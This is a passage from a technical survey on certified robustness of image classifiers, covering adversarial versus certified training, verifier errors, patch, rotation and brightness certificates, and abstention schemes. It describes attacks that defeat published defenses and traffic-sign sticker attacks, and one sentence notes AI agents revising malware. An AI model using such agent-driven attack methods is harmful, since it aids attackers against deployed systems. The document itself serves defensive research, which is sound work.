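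All three conditions also increased the number of unstable neurons. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because nobody can change the number of unstable neurons while holding everything else fixed, as De Bartolomeis and colleagues acknowledge.

Tighter bounds alone may not help. They did in this study for l2 changes and small l-infinity radii, but at larger l-infinity radii, training with IBP's looser bounds usually produces better networks. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović and Balunović, 2021) found that tighter bounds can make the training loss jump or become too sensitive to small changes in the weights. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) concludes that a good method needs both tight bounds and a smooth loss.

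### Mixing the two kinds of training

Newer methods combine the loss on attacked images, L_adv, with the IBP loss, L_IBP. De Palma and colleagues compare two ways of doing so, with a weight α between 0 and 1:

- MTL-IBP adds them: (1 − α)L_adv + αL_IBP.
- Exp-IBP multiplies them: L_adv^(1−α) × L_IBP^α.

The MTL-IBP sum and the Exp-IBP product both reduce to adversarial training at α = 0 and to IBP training at α = 1, but they can behave very differently in between. If L_adv = 1, L_IBP = 10,000 and α = 0.01, the sum is about 101, nearly all of it from the IBP term, while the product is about 1.1. In deep networks the IBP loss can be far larger than 10,000 at the start of training, which makes the sum hard to tune. On an 18-layer network at radius 8/255, IBP-certified accuracy was almost zero with MTL-IBP and nearly 20% with Exp-IBP.

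De Palma and colleagues then asked whether certified training could improve accuracy under attack. Exp-IBP prevented catastrophic overfitting, and in a few settings it matched or beat adversarial training with a five-step attack. On shallower networks with longer training, pure IBP beat ten-step adversarial training at large radii on CIFAR-10. Certified training is therefore not always worse under attack, but these comparisons used small networks. The leading adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 is much larger and used 300 million generated images in training.

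Part of the gap in the 2023 study may also have come from poor settings. Kaulen and colleagues retuned several methods, including two from that study, IBP and CROWN-IBP. At radius 2/255, CROWN-IBP gained almost six points of clean accuracy over the best published result. They also showed that the common habit of tuning on the test set makes certified models look better than they are. Models tuned on separate images always did worse on the test set.

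### Published defenses that failed

The usual reply to adversarial training's better scores is that many defenses looked strong until someone attacked them properly. When researchers first ran AutoAttack on a large set of published defenses, almost all scored lower than their developers had reported.

Of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models that RobustBench lists for radius 8/255, four classify fewer than 2% of images correctly under attack, compared with 0% for an undefended network. These four have clean accuracy between 89% and 94%, and two of them appeared at major conferences. A fifth model, which keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, scored 18.5% under AutoAttack and 7.4% when the attack ran longer.

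Even a good AutoAttack score can fall when someone finds a stronger attack, as has happened for 16 of the 98 models. The score dropped by less than 0.4 points for twelve of them and by between 2 and 11 points for the other four. Three of those four added a new component to a model that was already adversarially trained, and RobustBench lists a similar case on CIFAR-100, a benchmark with 100 classes. The table gives accuracy under attack.

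| Added component | Original model | With the component, AutoAttack | With the component, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the CIFAR-10 leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on another CIFAR-10 model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Each component seemed to make the model more robust, but each time a stronger attack brought the score below the original model's. MeanSparse removes small variations in the network's internal signals, which also makes gradients less useful to an attacker. The stronger attack got around this by using a smoother substitute to calculate gradients. For the Neural ODE block, testers also computed attacks on the original model and transferred them to the new one. The leading ImageNet model also uses MeanSparse, so its score of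 62.1% may be slightly too high.

On this record, AutoAttack is most likely to overrate a model with an unusual component that interferes with the attack. It has been much more reliable for models trained with plain adversarial training. The oldest such model on the list, from 2018, still has its AutoAttack score of 44.0%. The record may understate the problem, though, because testers do not attack every model equally hard. RobustBench also restricts which designs may enter, partly because some make particular attacks fail.

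Tailoring an attack to one defense used to require an expert's time, but AI agents like those Sophos found revising malware are reducing how much of that time is needed. Although those agents were not attacking adversarially trained image classifiers, an operator should not count on a shortage of skilled attackers to protect a defense.

### Errors in verifiers

A proof rules out unknown attacks only if the software that produced it is correct. The best evidence on this comes from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, which ran 13 tools on the same problems. A tool either proved a property, such as the robustness of one image, or gave a counterexample. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one.

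Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate, an unfinished newcomer, had 955 such failures. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 and solved 2,637 problems correctly. The winner, α,β-CROWN, made one error and solved 3,164 problems. Vibecheck, built largely with AI-written code, came second with 3,108 problems solved and no errors.

These published totals combine false alarms and false proofs, so they don't give the rate of false proofs. A tool raises a false alarm when it reports an attack but cannot produce it, which does no harm to an operator who relies on proofs. It gives a false proof when it claims to prove a property that has a real counterexample.

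False proofs are also hard to catch. If every tool wrongly accepts a property, no counterexample exposes the mistake. Two of the competition's benchmarks use problems with known answers to address this. One contains hidden counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find, and the winner made its only error there. The other converts logic puzzles, half of them solvable, into small networks. These benchmarks can reveal faults in a verifier, but passing them does not prove it correct.

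Certified accuracy can also understate robustness because verifiers run out of time on some images. The competition report describes two networks trained for radius 2/255 on CIFAR-10. The wider one had higher clean accuracy, 85.4% against 83.5%, but lower certified accuracy, 60.3% against 66.0%. The verifier failed to reach a verdict within 1,000 seconds on 14.3% of test images for the wider network and 6.6% for the other. The wider network may be just as robust, but its operator would have proof of robustness for fewer images.

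### Rounding and sampling errors

Most proofs assume that a network's arithmetic is exact, but computers round their results. In common 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format isn't precise enough to store 100,000,001. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, whereas subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. A network adds millions of numbers, and different chips or software may add them in different orders. If two classes have almost equal scores, the deployed network can give a different label from the one in the proof.

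Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, review earlier work on verifier errors. In a 2025 benchmark designed to expose rounding errors, 3% of the verifiers' verdicts were wrong. Other researchers built networks so that a verifier would accept false claims about them.

Rounding also makes it hard to tell which verifier is right when two disagree. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the rules by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and the judges could count both as correct. The 2026 competition required the altered input to lie exactly within the allowed range, and the organizers ran it through one fixed software setup. If the output missed the required threshold by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but its counterexample did not count against another tool's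 proof. The organizers concede that this setup also rounds, so its verdicts are repeatable but not necessarily correct. An operator can reduce the risk from rounding by requiring a margin well above the rounding error, or by using a verifier that accounts for rounding in its proof.

Randomized smoothing relies on random samples, so sampling error can make a certificate false. At the usual limit of a 0.1% chance of error per certificate, a service that issued a million certificates a day could issue up to about 1,000 false ones daily. A false certificate leads to a wrong answer only if an attacker also finds a change that exploits the error.

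An operator can greatly reduce this risk by accepting a slightly smaller certified radius. If all 100,000 noisy copies of an image agree, the certified radius is 3.81σ at an error probability of one in a thousand and 3.53σ at one in a billion. Making sampling errors a million times rarer therefore reduces the largest possible radius by about 7%. Software faults and rounding errors are more serious concerns because a user cannot make them rarer by changing a setting.

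A certificate also applies to only one set of weights. Le and Cao trained ten networks on MNIST that differed only in their random starting point. Their accuracies averaged about 99.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.06 points. But at an l-infinity radius of 0.007, a verifier could prove an average of only 54% of 100 test images robust, with a standard deviation of 29 points across the networks. The result shows that a developer who retrains a model has to certify it again, though these networks had ordinary training and certified training may vary less.

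### What the guarantee is worth

Despite these faults, a sound proof gives an operator a lower bound on robust accuracy, while attacks give only an upper bound. For the one certified model on the CIFAR-10 list, a verifier proves 32.24% of its answers robust and attacks leave 32.64% correct, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a point. For the leader, attacks show that robust accuracy is at most 73.71%, but nobody has proved that it is above zero.

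Whether that matters depends on how likely a collapse is. Suppose, pessimistically, that a new attack reduces the tested model's accuracy to zero with probability q. Its expected accuracy under attack is then 73.7% × (1 − q). At radius 8/255, this is lower than the best certified accuracy, 40.4%, only if q is above 45%. The record contains no evidence of a risk that high for plain adversarial training, and the certified model would make far more mistakes on clean images. At this radius, an operator who cares about average accuracy should choose the tested model.

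The choice is much closer for l2 changes of length 0.5, where the proof does not require giving up much clean accuracy. The fine-tuned smoothing model of Carlini and colleagues has 91.2% clean accuracy, about the same as the average adversarially trained model, and certifies 65.5% of images. The adversarially trained models average 76.4% accuracy under attack. By the same calculation, the certified model does better if q exceeds 14%. The best adversarially trained models would raise that threshold, and smoothing needs thousands of runs per image.

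Averages also don't show whether failures will be spread out or simultaneous. Once someone publishes a working attack, every copy of the tested model becomes vulnerable, and retraining may take weeks. A company that could replace the model quickly or switch to human review might accept that risk. An operator that could do neither might be better off with a lower but guaranteed accuracy than a higher one that a new attack could suddenly reduce, provided that the attacks it fears stay within the certified radius.

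## Which real disturbances a certificate covers

Most disturbances outside the laboratory change an image by far more than the usual certified radii. A sticker, a tilted camera or a change of light can alter thousands of pixel values. Researchers have built separate certificates for several of these changes, with losses in clean accuracy ranging from about one to 28 percentage points.

### Converting a radius from one norm to another

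An attacker doesn't have to measure changes with the norm that the defender certified. *Position* gives a rule for what a certificate in one norm guarantees in another. If an image has d values and a certificate covers every change of lp length up to r, then it covers every change of lq length up to

r × min(1, d^(1/q − 1/p)),

and some changes that are only slightly longer fall outside it. For the l-infinity norm, 1/q is zero.

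A 224-by-224 color image has d = 150,528 values, so an l2 certificate of radius r guarantees an l-infinity radius of r/√d, or about r/388. An l2 radius of 0.5 therefore covers changes of only a third of a gray level when every value changes, and changing every value by 8/255 gives an l2 length about 24 times that radius. An l-infinity certificate guarantees an l2 radius only equal to its own, because an attacker limited by l2 length can put the whole change into a single value. A certificate of 8/255 thus guarantees an l2 radius of only 0.03.

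Similar arithmetic gives the l2 length of some ordinary disturbances in an image of this size:

- Random sensor noise with a standard deviation of one gray level: about 1.5.
- One pixel turned from black to white: 1.7.
- The whole image brightened by a tenth of the full range: 39.
- A sticker over 2% of the image: up to 55.

All four exceed 0.5, and the last two exceed any l2 radius yet certified on ImageNet with useful accuracy. A model may still classify such images correctly, but the operator has no proof that it will. A model smoothed with σ = 0.25 will probably keep its label under sensor noise, because random noise rarely points toward a decision boundary and the model already takes a majority vote over copies with 64 times as much noise as the sensor adds.

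Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving*, call pixel-by-pixel changes infeasible as physical attacks. Someone attacking a self-driving car has to put a patch or painted texture on an object, or shine a light on it. Norm certificates instead fit an attacker who can edit the image file after the camera captures it.

### Stickers and patches

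The usual threat model for stickers is one square patch of limited size, placed anywhere, with any content. PatchCleanser, a 2022 defense that works with any image classifier, handles it by masking parts of the image. The masks form a grid and are large enough that at least one hides the whole patch wherever it is.

The defense classifies one copy of the image under each mask. If all the copies get the same label, it returns that label. Otherwise, it takes each copy whose label differs from the majority label and tries every possible second mask on it, one at a time. If the copy's label never changes, the defense returns that label. If none of these copies keeps its label, the defense returns the majority label.

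An image earns a certificate if the classifier labels the clean version correctly under every pair of masks. This guarantees the right label under attack because some mask M hides the patch. With M applied, the attacked image is identical to the clean one, so this masked copy gets the right label and keeps it under every second mask. A masked copy with a wrong label fails the second-mask check, because adding M hides the patch and restores the right label. If the right label is in the minority, the copy masked with M passes the check and the defense returns its label. If the right label is in the majority, no minority copy passes, so the defense returns the majority label.

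PatchCleanser reduces accuracy on ImageNet very little. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists an undefended vision transformer at 84.8%. With PatchCleanser, its clean accuracy is 83.9%, and 62.1% of images have a certificate against a patch covering 2% of the pixels. An earlier patch defense based on smoothing had a clean accuracy of 44.4% and certified 14.0% of images.

Lyu and colleagues report 75.5% certified accuracy for their method, which needs only one round of masks, but its voting rule appears to have a gap. Exactly k masks hide the patch, and the rule picks a label that appears exactly k times or, if there is none, the majority label. An attacker may be able to influence every masked copy in which the patch is still visible. If the attacker let one of those copies keep the right label and pushed the rest to a single wrong one, the right label would get k + 1 votes and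 the wrong label would win by majority. PatchCleanser's 62.1% is the safer figure until someone rules this out.

Traffic signs are harder, because a mask can hide the one symbol that matters. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested PatchCleanser on a German benchmark with 43 kinds of sign. With ordinary training, PatchCleanser certified 1.7% of images for a small network and 4.8% for a larger one. The small network misclassified about 3% of images when a mask was near the edge, but 50% to 59% under the four central masks. PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs for that network, since 30, 50 and 80 look the same without their digits.

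Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on masked signs, with extra masks over the center. Certified accuracy for the larger network rose to 60.0%, and clean accuracy with the defense was 93.7%. An ordinary network with no defense scored 99.2%, so the defended network's error rate on clean signs was nearly eight times as high (6.3% versus 0.8%). Training on masked images has also helped on ordinary photographs. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) raised PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet from 52.5% to 57.7%, for a 3% patch, by training on the masks that caused failures.

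PatchCleanser's certificate requires a clean image, which the operator doesn't have if the sign already carries a sticker. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that existing masking defenses cannot certify an attacked version of a certified image if the patch has fooled the underlying classifier. Their own defense can, because it applies up to four masks at once. For a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, about 0.5% of the image, it has 81.3% clean accuracy on ImageNet and can certify both the clean image and every patched version for 38.7% of images. For a 32-by-32 patch, that share drops to 15.6%.

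All these figures assume a single patch. Zhou and colleagues found that two competing defenses could not certify any image against two 48-by-48-pixel patches. One of these defenses was *PatchCURE* (2023), a successor to PatchCleanser that lets the user give up some robustness or accuracy for speed.

### Road tests of traffic-sign attacks

A sticker that fools a classifier may not work on a real car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. The attacks use printed stickers to stop a car from detecting a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign.

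Carmakers keep their recognition software secret, so the team computed the stickers on two public detection models and tested whether the stickers also worked on the cars. Only one car recognized both kinds of sign, which left five pairs of car and sign. Testing each pair with three attacks and two public models made 30 combinations. For each combination, the team drove toward the sign three times at 5 mph, in sunshine, on an empty rooftop parking structure.

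The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two, both of which involved the same car model's stop-sign recognition. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for stickers transferred to unfamiliar research models.

The cars' memory may be part of the reason. Three of the four kept a sign in memory after detecting it for one second, and it was still there a minute after the team had hidden the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are 20 such moments and the attack works at each independently with a probability of 90%, it hides the sign only 12% of the time. A fake sign has to fool the car only once, so with a 10% chance at each moment, it would succeed 88% of the time.

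Memory cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks the team tried, and the car that failed had it. The team also had to rebuild the attacks because the code was unpublished, and an attacker who bought the same car and adjusted the stickers to it might do better. An earlier paper, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), reports altered signs that consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving.

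The road tests support focusing protection on the system around the model, since the system can remember a sign without losing accuracy. But this memory also makes fake signs more dangerous, and a patch certificate would not help much against them because a fake sign can be a full-size poster, far larger than the small square the certificate covers.

### Rotation, lighting and blur

*TSS* (2020) extended randomized smoothing to changes that depend on one or two numbers, such as an angle or a brightness level. For brightness, the method randomly changes the brightness and contrast of many copies of the image and returns the label the classifier gives most often. Two brightness changes in a row are equivalent to a single change, so the reasoning behind the smoothing radius still applies, with two variables instead of 150,528 pixel values.

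Rotation is harder because the computer interpolates pixel values after every turn, so two rotations in a row do not exactly equal one rotation by the combined angle. *TSS* tests many angles separately and uses ordinary l2 certificates to cover the gaps between neighboring angles. This brings back the pixel noise and the resulting loss of accuracy.

*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) presents Super-DeepG, a tool from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA that certifies images without random sampling. For each pixel, it finds two straight lines that enclose every value the pixel can take as the image rotates, then passes these bounds through the network. Dividing the range of angles into small steps tightens the bounds. For rotations of up to 30 degrees on handwritten digits, it certified 86% of images with six-degree steps and 98% with one-degree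 steps.

The table compares these certificates with those for patches. "Attacked" means accuracy under the attacks that the researchers tried.

| Disturbance | Task | Ordinary model, clean | Ordinary model, attacked | Certified model, clean | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One patch, 2% of pixels | ImageNet | 84.8% | not reported | 83.9% | 62.1% | Lyu and colleagues |
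| One patch, 2.4% of pixels | Traffic signs | 99.2% | 76.6% | 93.7% | 60.0% | Saxena and colleagues |
| Brightness, up to 40% of the range | ImageNet | 74.4% | 18.4% | 72.2% | 70.0% | *TSS* |
| Shift of up to 100 pixels | ImageNet | 74.4% | 46.2% | 72.6% | 50.0% | *TSS* |
| Gaussian blur | ImageNet | 74.4% | 8.2% | 59.2% | 51.6% | *TSS* |
| Scaling by up to 30% | ImageNet | 74.4% | 49.8% | 50.8% | 26.4% | *TSS* |
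| Rotation of up to 30 degrees | ImageNet | 74.4% | 37.0% | 46.2% | 30.4% | *TSS* |
| Rotation of up to 10 degrees | CIFAR-10 | not reported | not reported | 80.5% | 63.1% | Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues |

In these results, certification does best on brightness changes. The certified model loses about two points of clean accuracy, and nearly every image it classifies correctly also has a certificate. The ordinary model's accuracy drops to 18.4% under attack. An operator who expects large changes in overall brightness has little reason not to use the certified model.

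Certifying an ImageNet model against scaling or rotation is a poor trade. The certified model loses 24 to 28 points of clean accuracy. Under attack, it scores 37.8% for rotation, against 37.0% for the ordinary model, and 36.4% for scaling, against 49.8%. These *TSS* figures come from 500 images, so the small difference for rotation means little, but the gap for scaling is too large to be chance.

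Super-DeepG's main advantage is speed. With the same settings on CIFAR-10, the older tool DeepG took about 2,390 seconds per image and Super-DeepG took 7.6. So far, Super-DeepG has certified larger images only with weak networks. On a reduced version of ImageNet, it certified 13.0% of images for rotations of up to five degrees, using a network with 26.0% clean accuracy. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues want to use the tool to verify networks that find runways during landing. That requires locating the runway in the image, and the tool currently handles only classifiers.

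Each certificate also covers an idealized version of the disturbance. The brightness certificate assumes that every pixel shifts equally and that values can go past pure white. It therefore doesn't cover a shadow across half a sign, which darkens only some pixels, or an overexposed image, because real cameras cut values off at white. Li, Liu and colleagues list projectors, lasers and flashlights among the tools for attacking cars. A patch certificate would cover a spot of projected light if the spot stayed inside the assumed square.

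Disturbances also occur together, and separate certificates for two disturbances do not cover their combination. On ImageNet, *TSS* certified 26.8% of images for rotation and brightness changes together, compared with 30.4% for rotation alone. Certified accuracy fell to 32.8% for blur, shift, brightness and contrast combined, even though the allowed range for each was smaller than in its separate test.

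### Weather and other natural corruption

Snow and fog have no simple mathematical description, such as the angle that describes a rotation. Certifying a classifier against them would first require a model of how they alter an image, and the proof would be only as good as that model. Li, Liu and colleagues describe a driving benchmark with 27 kinds of corruption, including weather, sensor noise, motion distortion and misaligned sensors, but existing certificates cover few of them.

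A certified model could still do better in bad weather, even if its certificate doesn't cover weather. *TSS* tested this on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which contain images degraded in about 20 ways, including fog, snow and frost. The certified models were trained to withstand a mixture of blur, shift, brightness and contrast changes. At the highest level of corruption on CIFAR-10-C, the certified model scored 67.4% and an ordinary model 53.9%. A model trained with AugMix, which mixes altered versions of each image and gives no certificate, scored 65.6%. On ImageNet-C, the certified model scored 21.9%, the ordinary model 18.3% and the AugMix model 25.7%.

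These results count against a simple reading of *Accuracy on the Line*, in which the model with higher clean accuracy should also do better under new conditions. But they do not show that certification caused the improvement. The certified models trained on altered images, and some of the test corruptions, such as changes in brightness and contrast, resemble those alterations. AugMix, which provides no certificate, gained more on ImageNet.

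CTBENCH, the benchmark that retrained many certified methods under equal conditions, concludes that certified training could improve accuracy on data unlike the training set. The evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. An operator worried about weather should test candidate models on images of bad weather, and try ordinary data augmentation before relying on a certificate that doesn't cover weather.

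### Edits to text and program files

Norms work badly for text and program files. If someone inserts one byte at the start of a file, every later byte shifts by one place, and a position-by-position comparison shows changes nearly everywhere. Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another, so here it is one. *Position* cites certificates based on edit distance as an example of work beyond norms.

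Smoothing can provide such a certificate by deleting bytes instead of adding noise. Suppose a defense makes many copies of a file, deletes each byte with probability s, and takes the most frequent label. If an attacker makes r edits, all the edited bytes disappear from a copy with probability at least sʳ. What remains then follows the same distribution as copies of the original file. The leading label's share of the votes, p, can therefore fall by at most 1 − sʳ, and the label cannot change while

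p − (1 − sʳ) > 1/2.

With p = 0.99 and s = 0.9, this certifies six edits. Deleting 99.5% of the bytes raises the number to 134, but the classifier must then recognize malware from one byte in 200. Images involve the same trade-off, because certifying a larger radius requires noise that hides more of the input.

Even a certificate covering 134 edits would not stop a malware author for long, because a program can carry thousands of extra bytes that it never runs, and each inserted byte counts as an edit. For text, the certified radius is often too large. Adding "not" and a space takes four edits and can reverse a sentence's meaning, so a certificate with a radius of four may guarantee that the label stays the same when it should change.

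### Foundation or false confidence

Mangal and colleagues defend norm-bounded robustness as a minimum requirement, and the case for it would be stronger if it also helped against other disturbances. The methods developed for it do carry over, and *TSS* and Super-DeepG both depend on them in their present form. *TSS* uses l2 certificates to cover the angles between those it samples, and it built some of its ImageNet models by further training networks that were already certified in l2. Super-DeepG adds one layer to an existing verifier and then uses the same bounds that certify norm-bounded changes.

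The guarantees themselves don't carry over, so a model certified at an l2 radius of 0.5 has no proof against a sticker or a 10% increase in brightness. PatchCleanser needs no norm certificates, and it has the smallest loss of clean accuracy in the table. Norm-bounded robustness is a foundation for some other certificates, mainly geometric ones, but an operator worried about stickers can skip it.

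*Position* argues that phrases such as "certified guarantee" suggest protection against any attack, so a company may decide that it needs no other security measures. Attackers can then rotate the image or switch to another norm. The paper warns that certificates could become "security theater", measures that look protective but achieve little.

*Position* argues that a partial guarantee could leave a system worse off than no guarantee, because false confidence could lead people to stop improving the model or neglect other defenses. The paper draws a parallel with differential privacy, a technique for limiting what people can learn about individuals from published data, where companies may use a formal guarantee as advertising. Its argument is a prediction about how people behave, and it does not describe an operator who dropped a safeguard because of a robustness certificate. Few certified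 models are in use, so there has been little chance to observe such a case.

Still, the concern is reasonable for norm certificates. Few buyers could judge whether an l2 radius of 0.5 is large or small, and anyone who took it as protection against stickers would be wrong. A statement such as "No single square sticker covering up to 2% of this image can change the label" is much harder to misunderstand, and buyers can compare it with the attacks they expect. Developers who publish a certificate should describe it in similarly concrete terms and name the common disturbances it leaves out.

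## Using certificates on individual inputs in operation

A system in use never learns the true label of the image it has just received. *Position* argues that a certificate does not show whether someone has altered the image either, since an altered image can also have a certificate. Anyone who reads "certified" as "safe" might therefore trust a successful attack. The argument is correct, but a certificate becomes informative once the operator can assume a limit on how much attackers change their inputs.

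### What a certificate shows about an attacked input

*Position* describes the certified radius as a distance within which the model's answer does not change. This is more careful than the description researchers often use, a distance within which no adversarial example exists. When the model classifies a clean image correctly, a large radius means that an attacker must change the image a lot to fool it. But if an attacker has already fooled the model, a large radius means that the model also gives the wrong answer for every input nearby.

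Attacked images may tend to have small certified radii because they often lie near a decision boundary, so an operator could review the inputs with the smallest radii first. *Position* accepts this as a rule of thumb but notes that no theory supports it, and considers a missing certificate the only reliable signal to act on. It also warns that certificates can help attackers, because anyone who sees the radius knows where not to search for an input that changes the answer. Operators should therefore show certificates only to people they trust.

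*Position* concedes that the answer stays constant under any attack within the certified radius, and this is enough to make a certificate useful. If an attacker turns an image x into z with a change of length at most r, a certificate for z at radius r also covers x, so the attack has not changed the answer. If changes this small do not alter the true class, a certified answer can be wrong only if the model would have been wrong about x anyway or the attack was longer than r.

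The certificate has to cover the change from the received input z back to the original input x, which isn't always the same kind of change as the attack. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) gives the example of text. If an attacker inserts words, the system has to certify the text it receives against deletions.

Checking inputs in operation also gives some protection against attacks longer than r. Suppose the model gives the right answer everywhere within R of x, but gives z a wrong answer with a certificate at radius r. The certificate means that every input within r of z gets the same wrong answer. The two regions cannot overlap, so z must be more than R + r away from x.

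With smoothing and Lipschitz bounds, an attack can also shrink the certified radius by at most its own length, apart from sampling error. Take an image with a correct answer and a certified radius R of 1.0, in a system that requires a radius r of 0.5:

- Attacks up to 0.5 (R − r) leave the right answer and its certificate in place.
- Attacks between 0.5 and 1.5 (R + r) may remove the certificate, but they cannot produce a wrong answer that has one.
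- Longer attacks may produce a wrong answer with a certificate.

An attacker limited to changes of size r can therefore remove the certificate only from images whose certified radius is below 2r, and may not succeed on all of them. The largest LipNeXt model for CIFAR-10 gives correct, certified answers for 81.7% of images at radius 36/255 and 68.6% at twice that radius. If an operator requires a certified radius of 36/255, an attacker with the same limit cannot cause an error on any of the 81.7%, but may be able to make the system refuse some of them, up to 13% of all images.

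### Refusing inputs without a certificate

The usual rule is to act on a certified answer and abstain otherwise. To judge this rule, an operator needs to know how many inputs the system would abstain on and how many of its certified answers would be wrong. Certified accuracy gives neither number, but Zargarbashi and colleagues also report the share of ImageNet images that get a certificate, whether or not the answer is right. The table gives their results for a smoothed ResNet-50, a common mid-sized network, with σ = 0.5. The last column is the third divided by the second.

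| Required l2 radius | Images with a certificate | Images with a certificate and a correct answer | Share of certified answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 53.6% | 83% |
| 0.50 | 54.7% | 47.6% | 87% |
| 0.75 | 45.5% | 41.1% | 90% |

At radius 0.5, this system would send 45% of unaltered images to people, and 13% of its own answers would be wrong. A better network would improve both figures. Requiring a larger radius makes the remaining answers more accurate, much as a confidence threshold does. An operator who only wants fewer mistakes on unaltered images could therefore use a more accurate model with a confidence threshold instead of a certificate.

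Test results have to include the inputs the model refuses to answer. *Robust Privacy* (2026), which uses smoothing to protect personal data, points out that leaving them out would overstate the guarantee. When the researchers measured how well their method stopped actual attacks, they made the model always answer, so that an attack could not fail simply because the model had refused.

In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) prove that enlarging the region in which a two-class classifier abstains raises its error on ordinary inputs and lowers its error under attack, whatever rule it uses. This happens because the classifier now withholds correct answers to some ordinary inputs in the added region, along with wrong answers to some attacked ones. The result depends on how they count errors, since refusing an ordinary input counts as an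 error but refusing an attacked one does not.

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object to treating refusals of attacked inputs as free. If a self-driving car refuses a slightly altered "speed limit 60" sign that it could have read, a person may have to set the speed. They therefore charge for each refusal according to the size d of the change, up to the attacker's limit ε. One version, the step loss, charges the full cost of 1 for changes up to a chosen size and nothing beyond it. Another, the ramp loss, falls gradually:

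cost of refusal = (1 − d/ε)ᵗ,

where a larger t makes the cost fall faster. A wrong answer always costs 1. For each test input, the attacker picks the change that costs the operator most, and the average of these costs is the total robust loss.

This measure can reverse the assessment of a model. Chen and colleagues tested CCAT, an earlier method that refuses low-confidence inputs, on handwritten digits with changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. It refused only 1.8% of clean digits. For 75.5% of digits, it classified the clean image correctly and either classified correctly or refused every attacked version, so its loss would be 0.245 if refusing attacked inputs added no loss. But for 99.3% of digits, some change of 0.02 or less made it refuse. With t = 1, each of those refusals incurs a loss of at least 1 − 0.02/0.4 = 0.95, so the total robust loss is at least 0.94.

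Chen and colleagues also analyze a rule that refuses every input within a set distance of the decision boundary, as a perfect certifier would. If that distance is increased, an attack must change an input more to cause an error but can change it less to cause a refusal. They prove that for some data no other rule gives a better guarantee. An operator who requires a larger certified radius faces the same tradeoff between errors and refusals.

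A refusal also helps only if the system has something safe to do next. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) survey components that watch a model for unsafe outputs and trigger a correction in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*. They found that most research covers how to detect errors and neglects how to respond. In their example of an emergency braking system, the car should stop for a pedestrian but only slow down slightly for a moving vehicle, and stopping for every object would make it far less usable. Braking at every missing certificate would be worse still. At 30 camera frames a second, a model that refused 30% of frames, as the ResNet-50 above did at its smallest radius, would trigger the brakes nine times a second.

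### Routing between an accurate and a certified model

An operator with too few people to review refused inputs could send them to a second model. Müller, Balunovic and Vechev (2021), in *Certify or Predict*, combine an accurate network that has no guarantee with a smaller certified one, in a design called ACE. For each input, a selector S outputs 1 to use the certified network and 0 to use the accurate one:

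F(x) = S(x) · F_certified(x) + (1 − S(x)) · F_accurate(x).

The combined system has a valid certificate only if the certified network's prediction and the selector's choice both stay the same throughout the radius. Without the second condition, an attacker could change the selector's choice and route the image to the unprotected network. The system's certified radius is therefore the smaller of the selector's radius and the certified network's radius.

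On CIFAR-10, ACE reached 90.1% clean accuracy and 27.5% certified accuracy against l-infinity changes of up to 2/255. Carlini and colleagues' fine-tuned smoothing model later achieved higher clean accuracy and higher certified accuracy against the same changes, although its certificates are probabilistic and take far more computation.

*Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) presents a smoothing version called ACES. Its selector chooses the certified network if the entropy of that network's class probabilities is at most a threshold θ. The entropy is low when the network puts nearly all the probability on one class. The system takes one vote over noisy copies of the input to choose the network and another to choose the class, and allows each vote half of the total error probability. If the first vote is too close to call, the system returns the class on which both networks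 agree, or abstains if they disagree.

The table shows their ImageNet results for several thresholds, using a ResNet-50 smoothed with σ = 0.5 and a larger accurate network.

| Threshold θ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at l2 radius 1.0 | Images sent to the certified network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 80.0% | 28.2% | 45.0% |
| 0.2 | 75.4% | 35.8% | 63.8% |
| 0.3 | 68.8% | 39.2% | 78.0% |
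| 1.0 | 57.2% | 42.2% | 100% |

Lowering θ from 1.0 to 0.3 raises clean accuracy by almost 12 points and lowers certified accuracy by only three. The loss is small because the images that move to the accurate network are those where the certified network had the lowest confidence, and it could rarely certify them at radius 1.0 anyway. But at θ = 0.1, more than half of the images go to a network with no protection, and an attacker who can choose which image to submit will pick one of those.

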